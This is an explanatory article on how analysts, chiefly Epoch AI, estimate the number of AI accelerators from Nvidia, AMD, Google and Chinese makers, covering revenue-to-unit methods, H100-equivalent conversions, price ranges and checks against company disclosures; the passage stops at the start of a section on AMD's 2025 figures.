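# Estimating the Global Stock of AI Accelerators by 2030

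## What exactly is being counted?

An AI accelerator is a data-centre chip specialised for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly huge numbers of multiplications and additions done at once. AI companies use accelerators to train models, which means adjusting their internal numbers using large amounts of data, and then to run the finished models for users, which is called inference. The largest seller is Nvidia, an American chip designer, which calls its accelerators GPUs after the graphics chips they descend from. Its Hopper generation includes the H100 and H200, and the next generation, Blackwell, includes the B200 and B300. AMD sells a competing line called Instinct. Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU (tensor processing unit), and Amazon designs Trainium. In China, Huawei makes the Ascend series and a smaller company, Cambricon, makes the Siyuan.

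AI forecasters want to know how many AI accelerators exist because computation is one of the main inputs to AI progress. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an estimate that about 40% of the growth in training computation came from using more chips, about 27% from better chips and about 33% from longer training runs. The number of chips in the world limits how large a training run can grow and how much capacity remains for experiments and serving users.

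Most makers do not publish unit sales, so outsiders estimate them. The most detailed public count comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Its *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025, about half of them Nvidia's.

Any count of AI accelerators depends on which chips it includes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* covers chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. It excludes Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips, Intel's Gaudi and the products of start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq, because Epoch judges that together these probably provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Their share of the number of chips may be larger. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own accelerators, but most of them are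 probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's capacity.

### Wafers, dies and packages

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all leading accelerators, whoever designs them. It prints many copies of a circuit on a silicon disc called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. The logic die does the arithmetic. It needs data very quickly, so TSMC mounts it beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC calls this process CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. The result is a package, which a buyer would recognise as one accelerator.

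Factories quote their capacity in wafers per month, so an analyst who knows how many wafers TSMC has set aside for a customer, and how many packages each wafer yields, can estimate output without sales data. Any stage of production can limit output, and in late 2025 Epoch AI considered high-bandwidth memory (HBM) perhaps the tightest constraint.

Confusing dies with packages can double a count. A Blackwell package holds two GPU dies, and when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, cited 6 million Blackwell GPUs in late 2025, he was counting dies, so the number of packages was 3 million. A GB200 "superchip" combines one CPU with two Blackwell packages, so a thousand superchips contain 2,000 accelerators and 4,000 GPU dies. HSBC analysts priced the superchip at $60,000 to $70,000, or $30,000 to $35,000 per accelerator. Dividing superchip revenue by the superchip price and treating the result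 as a GPU count would give half the number of accelerators Nvidia had sold.

### Stock, shipments and chips in use

The stock is every accelerator sold to date that analysts assume still works, while shipments are the number sold in a quarter or a year. The two can grow at different rates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while the amount newly installed was 2.7 times that of 2024. For every 100 units of computing power in the stock at the start of 2025, companies added 200 during the year and had added about 74 during 2024, so roughly three quarters of the stock at the end of 2024 was less than a year old.

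Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions of computing power grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* expresses the recent rate as a doubling time. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the stock of computing power had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 surge. Forecasters have to be careful about which rate they extend, because over four years 3.3 times a year compounds to a factor of nearly 120, and 2.5 times a year to 39.

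Chips also wear out or become uneconomic to run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* makes no deduction for this, on the reasoning that old chips hardly matter when sales grow fast. If shipments always grew 2.5-fold a year, the last two years' chips would make up 84% of all the computing power ever sold. But the argument weakens as growth slows. At 1.5-fold a year, the last two years' chips would make up only 56%, and since Epoch AI puts a chip's lifespan at three to six years, retirements would start to reduce the total noticeably.

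A chip that has been sold may not be in use yet. The maker ships it, the buyer takes delivery, and a data centre powers it on some time later. Epoch AI aims to count chips at the middle stage, when they are ready to install but not necessarily online, though the evidence doesn't always allow this. Its Google figures reflect chips that the supplier Broadcom has manufactured, and Amazon describes its Trainium chips as "landed", which could mean either delivered or operating. The gap between delivered and operating chips could be large at current growth rates. If the stock grows by a factor of 2.6 each year and a chip waits three months on average before it is switched on, about a fifth of the delivered capacity is idle at any moment.

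### One scale for different chips

A Siyuan and a Blackwell each count as one accelerator, but the Blackwell does many times more arithmetic per second. Analysts therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents (H100e):

**H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)**

"8-bit" means that each number in the calculation takes up eight binary digits. Epoch AI uses this format because AI companies now widely use it for inference and the major labs also train with it. It uses the H100 because that was the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

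Google's TPU v7 can do about 2.3 times as many such operations per second as an H100, so 1 million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. It takes about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to match one H100, so Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips equal about 930,000 H100e, well under half the capacity of the 1 million TPUs. One Cambricon Siyuan 590 equals about 0.26 H100e.

Converting chip counts to H100e changes growth rates as well as totals. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. Measured in H100e, shipments doubled to 2 million, because a larger share of the chips were the more powerful kind.

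The H100e formula does not include memory. The H200 differs from the H100 mainly in having 141 GB of HBM instead of 80 GB, so the two count as nearly equal in H100e. This matters little for training, which usually depends on raw arithmetic and is where Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate. It matters more for long conversations, because the model must keep a cache of everything that came before, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has found that this puts heavy demands on HBM.

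H100e also does not reflect how well software uses a chip or how an operator arranges a group of chips. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* describes an Nvidia design that assigns the memory-heavy part of inference to one set of chips and the arithmetic-heavy part to another. This keeps more of the hardware busy without changing peak operations per second.

The choice of eight bits usually matters little. Most chips double their speed when the numbers are half as long, so the ratio between two chips stays about the same. Blackwell is an exception because it has a fast 4-bit mode that Hopper lacks. IFP, a think tank, estimated that without exports or smuggling the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power from 2026 production as China, depending on whether Blackwell is rated at eight bits or four. Chip specifications can also be unclear. Published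 figures for Huawei's Ascend 910B vary from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and Huawei has published no 8-bit figure for the newer 910C, so Epoch AI assumes that it is twice the 16-bit one.

In November 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposed an Inference Performance Index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and the connections between chips. Later that month, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applied the index to the world's stock of AI chips. Capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a long task in many steps, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while peak 8-bit compute, which omits both factors, had grown 2.6 times.

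*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report, describes the calculation, which compares all chips sold by the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold by a year later. The 90% interval for the growth is 4.2 to 5.1 times. Li modelled how many requests each chip could serve at once if every request carried 262,000 tokens (word fragments) of stored context and about 1,000 new ones. On that workload, one GB300, the version of Blackwell Ultra in Nvidia's large racks, can serve as many requests at once as eight H200s, a far bigger lead than in peak 8-bit operations. Blackwell chips made up about 73% of the world's agentic inference capacity in mid-2026 but only 50% of its peak compute.

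One weakness of the index is that it also leaves out the maturity of the software. In a test with a real model, Kimi K3, a GB300 handled about half the load that Li's formula predicted. The 4.6 figure would still hold if every chip fell short by half, but the true growth was lower if software runs better on older chips than on new ones, which seems plausible. The jump also may not repeat, since the next step, from the GB300 to Nvidia's coming Vera Rubin chips, should bring a gain of about 2.2 times per chip, compared with eight times for the last step. H100e is therefore a reasonable unit for estimating how large a training run the world could support, but it has recently understated by a wide margin the growth in how many AI agents the world could run.

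### From revenue to a number of chips

Companies must report revenue even when they keep unit sales to themselves, and most estimates start there:

**units = revenue × share of revenue from this chip ÷ average selling price**

The share is needed because one revenue line usually covers several products. The average selling price is what the maker receives per chip across all its customers, and this is often well below the price reported in the news.

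Cambricon is a useful test of the equation because it discloses unit sales. It sold 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch AI excludes about 7,200 small chips for devices outside data centres, which leaves about 110,200 Siyuan 590s. These brought in 6.48 billion yuan, or about 58,800 yuan each, up from about 46,600 yuan in 2024 by the same calculation. If Cambricon had published no unit figures, an analyst who divided the 2025 revenue by the 2024 price would have estimated about 139,000 chips, 26% too many. Revenue was exact and the share was close to 100%, so the whole error would have come from the change in price.

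For most makers, the share of revenue from each model is also uncertain. Suppose a company earned $10 billion from accelerators in a quarter, and an analyst believes that 40% to 60% of it came from one model, which sold for $20,000 to $30,000. The middle values give 200,000 chips. The extremes give 133,000 and 300,000, but both require the share and the price to be at the ends of their ranges at once, which is unlikely.

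Monte Carlo simulation can take this into account. A computer picks a share and a price at random from their ranges, works out the units, and repeats the process thousands of times. If every value in each range is equally likely and the two inputs vary independently, half of the results fall below 200,000 and 90% fall between about 152,000 and 264,000. That range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, is the 90% interval. Most of Epoch AI's intervals run from about two thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it.

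A 90% interval is reliable only if its input ranges are. The simulation doesn't include any product line that the analyst forgot. It also assumes that the inputs are independent. If the company cut its price in the same quarter in which the model's share rose, both changes would push the count upwards, and the correct interval would be wider.

The last adjustment converts fiscal quarters to calendar quarters. Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, and Broadcom's ends around the start of November. Epoch AI assumes that a company sells at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter. Suppose a company sold 900,000 chips from November to January and 1.2 million from February to April. The first calendar quarter then gets a third of the earlier figure (300,000) and two thirds of the later one (800,000), for a total of 1.1 million. When sales are rising, fewer than two thirds of the February-to-April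 chips have been sold by the end of March, so the method slightly overestimates the stock at that date.

### Who publishes the counts

Epoch AI discloses the most about how it makes its estimates. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman) offers the full dataset as a free download, and Epoch AI also publishes the code for its Nvidia, AMD and TPU models. Its stated purpose is to understand AI's progress and effects on society, not to give financial advice. It is not wholly detached from the industry, since it advertises expert help and says leaders at OpenAI, DeepMind and elsewhere trust its work.

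SemiAnalysis sells much of its research to subscribers, and outsiders usually see its conclusions without the model behind them. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, which introduces its free performance benchmark, describes the benchmark as independent and vendor neutral and lists AI labs and the capacity planners of large data-centre operators among its users. SemiAnalysis estimates these companies' purchases, so they can give it good information but also have reasons to care what it publishes.

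Analysts at banks such as Morgan Stanley and HSBC count chips to value chipmakers' shares for clients who trade them. Their figures usually reach the public second-hand. For example, Alderson's *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?* reproduces a Morgan Stanley table that puts Nvidia's share of TSMC's 2026 CoWoS output at 60%. Market-research firms such as IDC and Omdia sell their data to the industry. In its work on Cambricon, Epoch AI notes that outside analysts do not publish their models, so it treats their numbers as point estimates.

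Estimates for Huawei's chips in 2025 differ widely. SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the Ascend 910B and 653,000 of the stronger 910C, while the broker Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The totals, 805,000 and 700,000, are only 15% apart. At Epoch AI's conversion rates, however, they come to about 555,000 and 390,000 H100e, a gap of more than 40%, because SemiAnalysis expected a larger share of 910Cs. The US Commerce Department gave a total of just 200,000 chips. Epoch AI suspects that the department was counting only chips made entirely within China. The department also runs the export controls on Huawei's suppliers, so a low number would suit it. Epoch AI used SemiAnalysis's estimate for the 910C because it was far more detailed.

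That choice makes the published counts less independent of one another than they look. Epoch AI's prices come partly from SemiAnalysis and the banks, and others repeat Epoch AI's figures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a widely read annual survey, reports that world computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and that Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the total. Both figures match Epoch AI's, probably because they come from Epoch AI.

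## How are Nvidia's shipments worked out from its revenue?

Nvidia is the best test of counting chips from revenue, because it reports data-centre revenue every quarter and has occasionally disclosed how many chips it had sold. Errors also matter most for Nvidia, since it accounts for about half of all accelerators. Epoch AI applies the revenue equation to each quarter since 2022, one chip model at a time.

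### From data-centre revenue to chip revenue

Nvidia reports revenue from all its accelerators under Data Center, which has brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue since 2024. It reports gaming cards and chips for cars separately. Until early 2026, Nvidia split Data Center revenue into compute and networking. Epoch AI leaves out networking, which covers the cables, switches and other parts that connect chips.

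In the year to January 2025, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $115.3 billion, of which $102.3 billion came from compute. Epoch AI says compute has made up 80 to 85% of the total in recent years, but its own figures are 82% for the year to January 2024, 89% for the next year and 84% for the nine months to October 2025. Nvidia gave no explicit split for the year to January 2023, so Epoch AI assumed compute made up 75%. This assumption has little effect on the total because that year contributed only $11 billion of the $264 billion in compute revenue that the model covers.

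Compute revenue also includes AI software and Nvidia's cloud service. These brought in about $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion total in 2024, so Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99% of compute revenue came from hardware. The cloud service doesn't require a separate count of chips because it runs mostly on chips that Nvidia sold to other companies and rents back.

### Dividing the revenue among chip models

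The split between models matters because their prices differ. At Epoch AI's 2024 prices, $1 billion of revenue represents about 35,000 H100s or about 82,000 H20s, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules. Nvidia doesn't regularly publish a breakdown, so Epoch AI estimates one from what executives tell investors each quarter.

Some of these remarks are precise. Nvidia reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter ending January 2025, and said that Blackwell was "nearly 70%" of data-centre compute in the next quarter. Others are less exact. Nvidia said H100 revenue was "much higher" than that of its predecessor, the A100, by January 2023, which rules out an even split but fits an H100 share of either 65% or 85%. Nvidia never separated the H200 from the H100, so Epoch AI treats them as one product. It estimates that the newer B300 made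 up about half of Blackwell revenue in the quarter to July 2025 and two thirds in the quarter after.

For most of the period, export rules meant that Nvidia sold different models in China than elsewhere, so analysts can use its revenue by country to estimate revenue by product. China accounted for 19% of data-centre sales while the A800 and H800 were legal there, so Epoch AI attributes about 20% of revenue to those two chips until October 2023. For 2024, it assigns China's share of about 13% to the H20. Applying that share to the year's compute revenue gives about $13 billion, or 1.1 million H20s at $12,200 each. Analysts cited by Reuters put 2024 shipments at about 1 million. The agreement is reassuring, though Epoch AI used the same Reuters report to set the price.

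Epoch AI sets the revenue from some products to zero, mainly the L40, a cheaper data-centre GPU released in early 2023. The L40's revenue is therefore counted in the H100's total.

### What Nvidia earns per chip

Nvidia doesn't publish a price list, so Epoch AI combines press reports, analysts' estimates and production costs into a range for each model:

| Chip | Price range | Middle of range |
|---|---|---|
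| A100, 2022–23 | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 |
| H100 and H200, 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | $30,700 |
| H100 and H200, 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | $28,200 |
| H100 and H200, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | $25,600 |
| H800 | $25,000–35,000 | $29,600 |
| H20, 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 |
| H20, 2025 | $10,000–13,000 | $11,400 |
| B200 | $33,000–42,000 | $37,200 |
| B300 | $38,000–49,000 | $43,100 |

The middle price is the geometric mean of the low and high prices, which is the square root of their product. Epoch AI uses this instead of the ordinary average, which is slightly higher, because it assumes that an estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a given factor.

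The H100 has the most price evidence, but it conflicts. CNBC reported in March 2024 that analysts put the price at $25,000 to $40,000. Six months later, the Financial Times quoted SemiAnalysis as saying that Nvidia was charging $20,000 to $23,000 after recent cuts. Throughout this period, public listings for complete servers came to about $35,000 per GPU. The figures differ partly because the largest customers get discounts that listings don't show, and partly because some prices are for a bare chip and others are for a full server.

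The H200 raises the average price. It has 61 GB more high-bandwidth memory than the H100, and at $10 to $20 per GB the extra memory costs Nvidia about $1,000. Nvidia's gross margin is around 75%, so production costs are about a quarter of the price, and an extra $1,000 of cost would probably add about $4,000 to it. Epoch AI uses the same reasoning for the B300, whose additional 100 GB or so would add about $6,000 to the price of a B200.

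Estimates of the B200's price based on production costs are lower than those based on market reports. Epoch AI estimates that the chip costs about $6,400 to make, which implies a price of $25,000 to $32,000 at a margin of 75 to 80%. Huang said in March 2024 that it would cost $30,000 to $40,000. But most B200s are sold in a rack called the NVL72, which holds 72 of them along with CPUs and networking. SemiAnalysis put the price of the rack at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, while HSBC estimated $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU.

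Part of that money is counted as Nvidia's networking revenue, so it has to be subtracted. Networking was 18% of data-centre revenue at the time, and subtracting 18% from SemiAnalysis's figures leaves $36,000 to $40,000. Epoch AI judged $35,000 to $40,000 the most likely range, then widened it to $33,000 to $42,000, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled". The B300's range is 10 to 20% higher than the B200's.

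### The server premium

Nvidia's compute revenue from a complete server includes the case, the CPUs and other components as well as the GPUs. One estimate put the price of an H100 server with eight GPUs at 38% more than the GPUs alone. At $25,000 per GPU, $1 billion of revenue would mean 40,000 chips if Nvidia sold only bare chips, but about 29,000 if it sold only complete servers.

Most buyers of H100 servers got them from companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which bought the GPUs from Nvidia and assembled the servers. A 2023 article estimated that servers packaged by Nvidia made up 20% of its data-centre revenue. At that share, $1 billion of revenue would represent about 37,800 chips, so an analyst who ignored the premium on Nvidia's servers would overcount by about 6%. Some of the extra parts in those servers are networking equipment, which reduces the error further.

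The premium is harder to pin down for Blackwell. By far its most common form is the NVL72, a rack that contains many more of Nvidia's own parts than an H100 server did. But server makers and the large cloud companies assemble some of these racks themselves, and Nvidia then earns nothing from the generic parts. No one outside Nvidia knows how many racks are assembled this way. Epoch AI widens its price ranges to allow for the server business instead of modeling it separately, so part of the uncertainty in those ranges is about what Nvidia was selling.

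### One quarter worked through

Nvidia's disclosures for the quarter that ended in October 2025 were unusually good. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* gives compute revenue of $43.03 billion and networking revenue of $8.19 billion. According to VectorShift's summary, which draws on the earnings call, Hopper brought in only about $2 billion and the H20 about $50 million.

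Subtracting 3% of compute revenue for software and cloud leaves $41.7 billion, and subtracting Hopper and H20 revenue leaves $39.7 billion for Blackwell. Two thirds of that, $26.5 billion, came from the B300 and the remaining $13.2 billion from the B200. At the middle prices in the table, that is about 613,000 B300s and 355,000 B200s, or 968,000 Blackwell chips. The $2 billion of Hopper revenue adds about 78,000 chips.

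The Blackwell total would be about 855,000 chips if prices were at the top of their ranges and about 1.1 million if they were at the bottom. Raising the software deduction from 1% to 5% removes only about 40,000 chips. Price is the largest source of uncertainty in a quarter like this one, when Nvidia has disclosed so much about the mix.

### Hopper against Nvidia's own figure

In late 2025, Huang disclosed that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs for a total of $100 billion. He excluded sales to China, though the total would count any chips smuggled there as sales to other countries. That is an average of $25,000 per chip.

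Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of the revenue to Hopper, excluding networking. At $25,000 per chip, that would be 5 million chips, well above Huang's count of 4 million. At $30,000, it would be 4.2 million. Epoch AI's price ranges are closer to $30,000, and its model gives 4.3 million H100s and H200s, about 8% more than Huang's count.

The difference in revenue is larger. Epoch AI lists several possible reasons for the extra $26 billion, and most of them are too small:

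- The L40's revenue is mixed in with Hopper's. The only forecast that Epoch AI found put L40 sales at $2 billion to $3 billion in 2023, so the chip might account for a tenth of the gap.
- Software and cloud revenue could be higher than the model assumes. To explain the whole gap, it would have to take another fifth of the revenue from the Hopper years, when it was about 2% of compute revenue in 2024.
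- Some of the revenue could belong to the A100 or to Blackwell. Nvidia's remarks about both transitions were fairly specific, which leaves little room for an error of this size.
- Complete servers bring in more revenue per chip than bare GPUs do. This would help if Huang had counted only the GPUs, but a figure for Hopper sales would more naturally include the servers.

The remaining explanation is rounding. Huang may have rounded $126 billion to the nearest hundred billion, which is plausible because his matching figure for Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, was $500 billion. According to Wccftech, Nvidia clarified that the $500 billion included networking products. If the $100 billion did too, Huang's figures imply less than $25,000 of compute revenue per chip, and the gap between his revenue figure and Epoch AI's is wider than $26 billion. The number of chips is therefore a much better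 check on the model than the revenue.

Even that check is weaker than it looks, because Epoch AI partly fitted its prices to Nvidia's figure of 4 million. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 the team found a bug that had made the model use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Correcting the bug raised the Hopper count above Nvidia's disclosure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which brought the total almost back to where it had started. The adjustment was reasonable, since a disclosure from the seller is better evidence than press reports of prices. But it makes the close match poor evidence of how accurate the method would be for a company that disclosed nothing.

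### Blackwell against Nvidia's own figure

The model's Blackwell count was further off. It gives 1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s up to October 2025, or 2.54 million chips in all. Huang's figure of 6 million dies is 3 million chips at two dies each, so the model is about 15% too low. Rounding can't explain the gap, because 2.54 million chips contain only 5.1 million dies, and the head of a listed company would be more likely to round a sales figure down than up.

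Epoch AI may have counted some of Blackwell's revenue as Hopper's, which would fit with the slightly high Hopper count, but this could not explain the whole Blackwell shortfall from February to October 2025. At the model's prices, the missing 460,000 Blackwell chips would have brought in about $18 billion, and Hopper's revenue in the model was only about $12 billion to $16 billion over that period. The rest would have to come from the quarter before, for which Nvidia reported Blackwell revenue of $11 billion.

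If the model has too many B300s and too few of the cheaper B200s, correcting the mix would raise its count to at most about 2.7 million. That figure assumes that all of the model's Blackwell revenue, about $100 billion, came from B200s, but Nvidia has said that the B300 was selling in large volumes by July.

Nvidia also sold some Blackwell chips outside the racks, at lower prices. If a fifth of all Blackwell chips were standalone B200s sold at $30,000, the average revenue per chip would fall by about 5%, which would explain roughly a third of the gap. The share was probably smaller, given how dominant the NVL72 appears to be.

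The remaining explanation is that Epoch AI's Blackwell prices are too high in general, which could explain the whole gap by itself. For $100 billion of revenue to equal 3 million chips, the average price has to be about $33,000, compared with about $39,000 in the model. HSBC's rack prices, which were lower than SemiAnalysis's, give 2.9 million to 3.2 million chips after subtracting 10 to 18% for networking.

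Separate evidence also supports a higher count. Nvidia said that by April 2025 the largest cloud companies were installing almost 1,000 NVL72 racks a week. That is about 72,000 GPUs a week, or more than 900,000 a quarter, not counting other customers. The model's estimate averages only about 800,000 Blackwell chips a quarter from May to October.

Reports differ on which period Huang's 6 million covered. *NVIDIA at GTC October*, a summary of his speech, describes it as what Nvidia expected to ship in Blackwell's first five quarters of production. Five quarters would run to January 2026, when the model's total would be well above 3 million and the error would be in the opposite direction. Epoch AI, which examined Huang's slide, reads the figure as chips shipped through October, and the rack installations fit that reading better.

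Nvidia's unit sales figures can be misleading. In March 2025, Manufacturing Dive reported that Huang's slides showed more than 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs sold that year to the four largest American cloud companies, nearly three times the number of Hopper chips sold in 2024. If these were dies, two to a chip, they made up 1.8 million chips, worth about $67 billion at $37,000 each. Nvidia's entire data-centre revenue from February to April was $39.1 billion, according to its table of quarterly results, so the 3.6 million must have included orders that Nvidia had yet to fill. Counting dies also exaggerated the growth, because 1.8 million chips is less than 50% more than the Hopper figure.

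### Rival counts for 2023

Published estimates of Nvidia's 2023 output range from 650,000 to 3.76 million GPUs, mostly because they cover different things. The highest comes from TechInsights, a semiconductor research firm, and includes all data-centre GPUs. Omdia's estimates of H100 deliveries to large buyers, including 150,000 each for Meta and Microsoft, add up to about 650,000. An informal tally that AI forecasters have used gives about 1 million H100 equivalents (H100e), based on deliveries to the biggest customers and Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

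Epoch AI's method starts from Nvidia's compute revenue, which was $38.9 billion in the year to January 2024. If H100s accounted for 80% of what was left after the software deduction, Nvidia sold about 980,000 of them at $30,700 each. The true number was probably lower, since the A100 was still selling early in the year. The A800s and H800s sold to China would add between 250,000 and 600,000 chips, depending on how many were the cheaper A800.

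Omdia's 650,000 is well below this total, with the rest going to smaller cloud companies, server makers' other customers and any remaining buyers. The tally of 1 million H100e is also consistent with this total, since an A100 counts as only about 0.32 H100e and older chips therefore add little. But the tally rests on the same deliveries and revenue as the other estimates, so it provides little independent support.

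The 3.76 million units can't all be H100-class chips. If about 1 million H100s brought in $30 billion, the other 2.8 million units brought in less than $9 billion, or about $3,100 each, which is less than a third of the price of an A100. If the total is right, most of them must have been small cards for tasks such as video processing and light inference. A forecaster who counted all 3.76 million as H100s would start with almost four times too many.

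### The quarter that ended in October 2026

Nvidia's revenue is much higher now than in the period that Huang's disclosures cover. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 25, 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that nearly $20 billion of this came from Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, in its first quarter of production shipments.

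Epoch AI's next step would be to separate out the compute revenue, but Nvidia has made this harder. According to Our World in Data, the company reorganised its reporting in the quarter that ended in April 2026. It now splits data-centre revenue into one figure for hyperscalers, meaning the largest cloud and internet companies, and one for all other customers. This helps show who owns the chips, but not how many there are. Nvidia still reports a segment called "Compute & Networking", but it doesn't separate the two.

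The split between compute and networking revenue disappeared gradually. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q1 FY2027* (2026) gives $60 billion for compute and $15 billion for networking in the April quarter. Nvidia's release for the July quarter (2026) doesn't contain the split, but in Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that networking revenue had grown 18% from the previous quarter, which puts it at about $18 billion. AlphaSense's summary of the November call gives neither an amount nor a growth rate for networking.

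| Quarter ended | Data centre | Compute | Networking |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $51.2 billion | $43.0 billion | $8.2 billion |
| April 2026 | $75.2 billion | $60 billion | $15 billion |
| July 2026 | $89.0 billion | about $71 billion (inferred) | about $18 billion (inferred) |
| October 2026 | $107.6 billion | not reported | not reported |

Networking's share of data-centre revenue rose from 16% in the October 2025 quarter to 20% in the April and July 2026 quarters. If it stayed at 20%, compute revenue in the October 2026 quarter was about $86 billion, or $83.5 billion after deducting 3% for software and cloud.

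Rubin's $20 billion covers the whole platform, including networking, so about $16 billion of it was probably compute. No good estimate of Rubin's price exists yet, but Nvidia's statements allow a rough one. On the August call, Kress put Nvidia's potential revenue from Vera Rubin at $40 billion per gigawatt of data-centre capacity, and said that a planned 4.25-gigawatt site could hold about 1.5 million GPUs per generation. That is $170 billion for the site, or about $113,000 per GPU, including its share of the CPUs and networking. Dividing the full $20 billion by that figure gives about 175,000 Rubin chips shipped. The estimate is loose, because the site may hold later generations that use more power per chip. If Nvidia earns $80,000 per Rubin chip instead, the count is 250,000.

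Nvidia still sells some Hopper chips. AlphaSense lists $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China, which is about 94,000 chips at the 2025 price. That leaves about $65 billion, but some of it came from products that aren't GPUs. Nvidia now sells its Vera CPU separately, and it had planned to begin volume shipments of inference chips based on technology from the start-up Groq. If these products brought in $3 billion, Blackwell brought in about $62 billion. Assuming all of that came from B300s at $43,100 each, Nvidia shipped about 1.4 million Blackwell chips and about 1.7 million accelerators altogether.

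The same steps gave just over 1 million chips for October 2025, so the number grew by a little over 60% while data-centre revenue more than doubled. Most of the difference comes from the higher networking share and the move to more expensive chips.

Losing the networking figure makes the method less precise, but the uncertainty about prices has a larger effect. Each percentage point of error in the networking share changes the count by about 24,000 B300s, so an analyst who still used the 16% share from a year earlier would overcount by about 100,000 chips, or 6%. The B300's price range alone allows for 1.3 million to 1.6 million Blackwell chips. But an error in the networking share would grow, undetectably without new disclosures, if networking keeps outpacing compute. In the year to April 2026, networking revenue nearly tripled while compute revenue rose 77%.

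The deduction for non-hardware revenue will also need revisiting. Nvidia now guarantees smaller cloud companies a minimum income in exchange for part of their rental revenue above that level. According to Tom's Hardware, these agreements amounted to $32 billion by October 2026. Nvidia has already counted the chips in these data centres as sales, so dividing its share of the rental revenue by a chip price would add accelerators that don't exist.

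Nvidia will raise prices in the quarter after its fiscal year ends in January 2027, but it hasn't disclosed how large the increases will be or which products they will cover. Until then, it is absorbing higher component costs to honour orders it took at the old prices, which suggests that the 2025 price range for the B300 still roughly held in October. After the increase, dividing revenue by the old prices would overcount the chips, as it would have for Cambricon.

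## How are AMD and Google chips counted when their sales are not reported?

AMD and Google chips are harder to count than Nvidia's because neither company publishes its revenue from accelerators alone. AMD reports revenue from its Instinct accelerators together with revenue from its EPYC server processors. Google has kept most of its TPUs for its own services and for customers who rent them through Google Cloud, so its spending on them appears only in the accounts of its suppliers, mainly the American chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI applies the revenue equation to both companies, but it must first estimate the revenue to divide by a price.

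### AMD's accelerators in 2024

AMD's Data Center segment brought in $12.6 billion in 2024. Epoch AI divides this revenue using two statements from the company. AMD disclosed that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion that year, and its chief executive, Lisa Su, said that quarterly revenue from the MI300 series, the main Instinct line at the time, first passed $1 billion in the second quarter.

These statements narrow the split more than they might seem to. If the second quarter was the first above $1 billion, the first quarter was below it, so Instinct probably brought in about $2 billion at most in the first half of the year. That leaves at least $3 billion for the second half, or 40% of the segment's $7.4 billion. Epoch AI filled in the rest by assuming that Instinct's share rose steadily:

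| Quarter | Data Center revenue | Instinct share | Instinct revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | $2.34 billion | about 30% | about $0.7 billion |
| Q2 2024 | $2.83 billion | about 36% | just over $1 billion |
| Q3 2024 | $3.55 billion | about 42% | about $1.5 billion |
| Q4 2024 | $3.86 billion | about 47% | about $1.8 billion |
| Q1 2025 | $3.67 billion | 35–45% | $1.3–1.7 billion |
| Q2 2025 | $3.24 billion | 25–40% | $0.8–1.3 billion |
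| Q3 2025 | $4.34 billion | 40–53% | $1.7–2.3 billion |

The 2024 total is much more certain than the quarterly figures. If Epoch AI assigns too large a share of the chips to the third quarter, it must assign too small a share to the fourth, but the year's count stays the same.

Prices are a bigger problem. Epoch AI puts the MI300X, AMD's rival to the H100, at $10,000 to $15,000. AMD also sold about 44,500 of a variant called the MI300A for El Capitan, a US government supercomputer. Epoch AI used the cost of the machine to estimate that these sold for $6,000 to $7,500 each, or about $300 million in total. If the other $4.7 billion all came from MI300Xs, AMD sold between 313,000 and 470,000 of them. The true number was probably in the upper half of that range, because the bank Citi reported that Microsoft, a major customer, was paying about $10,000 each.

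### Why 2025 is less certain

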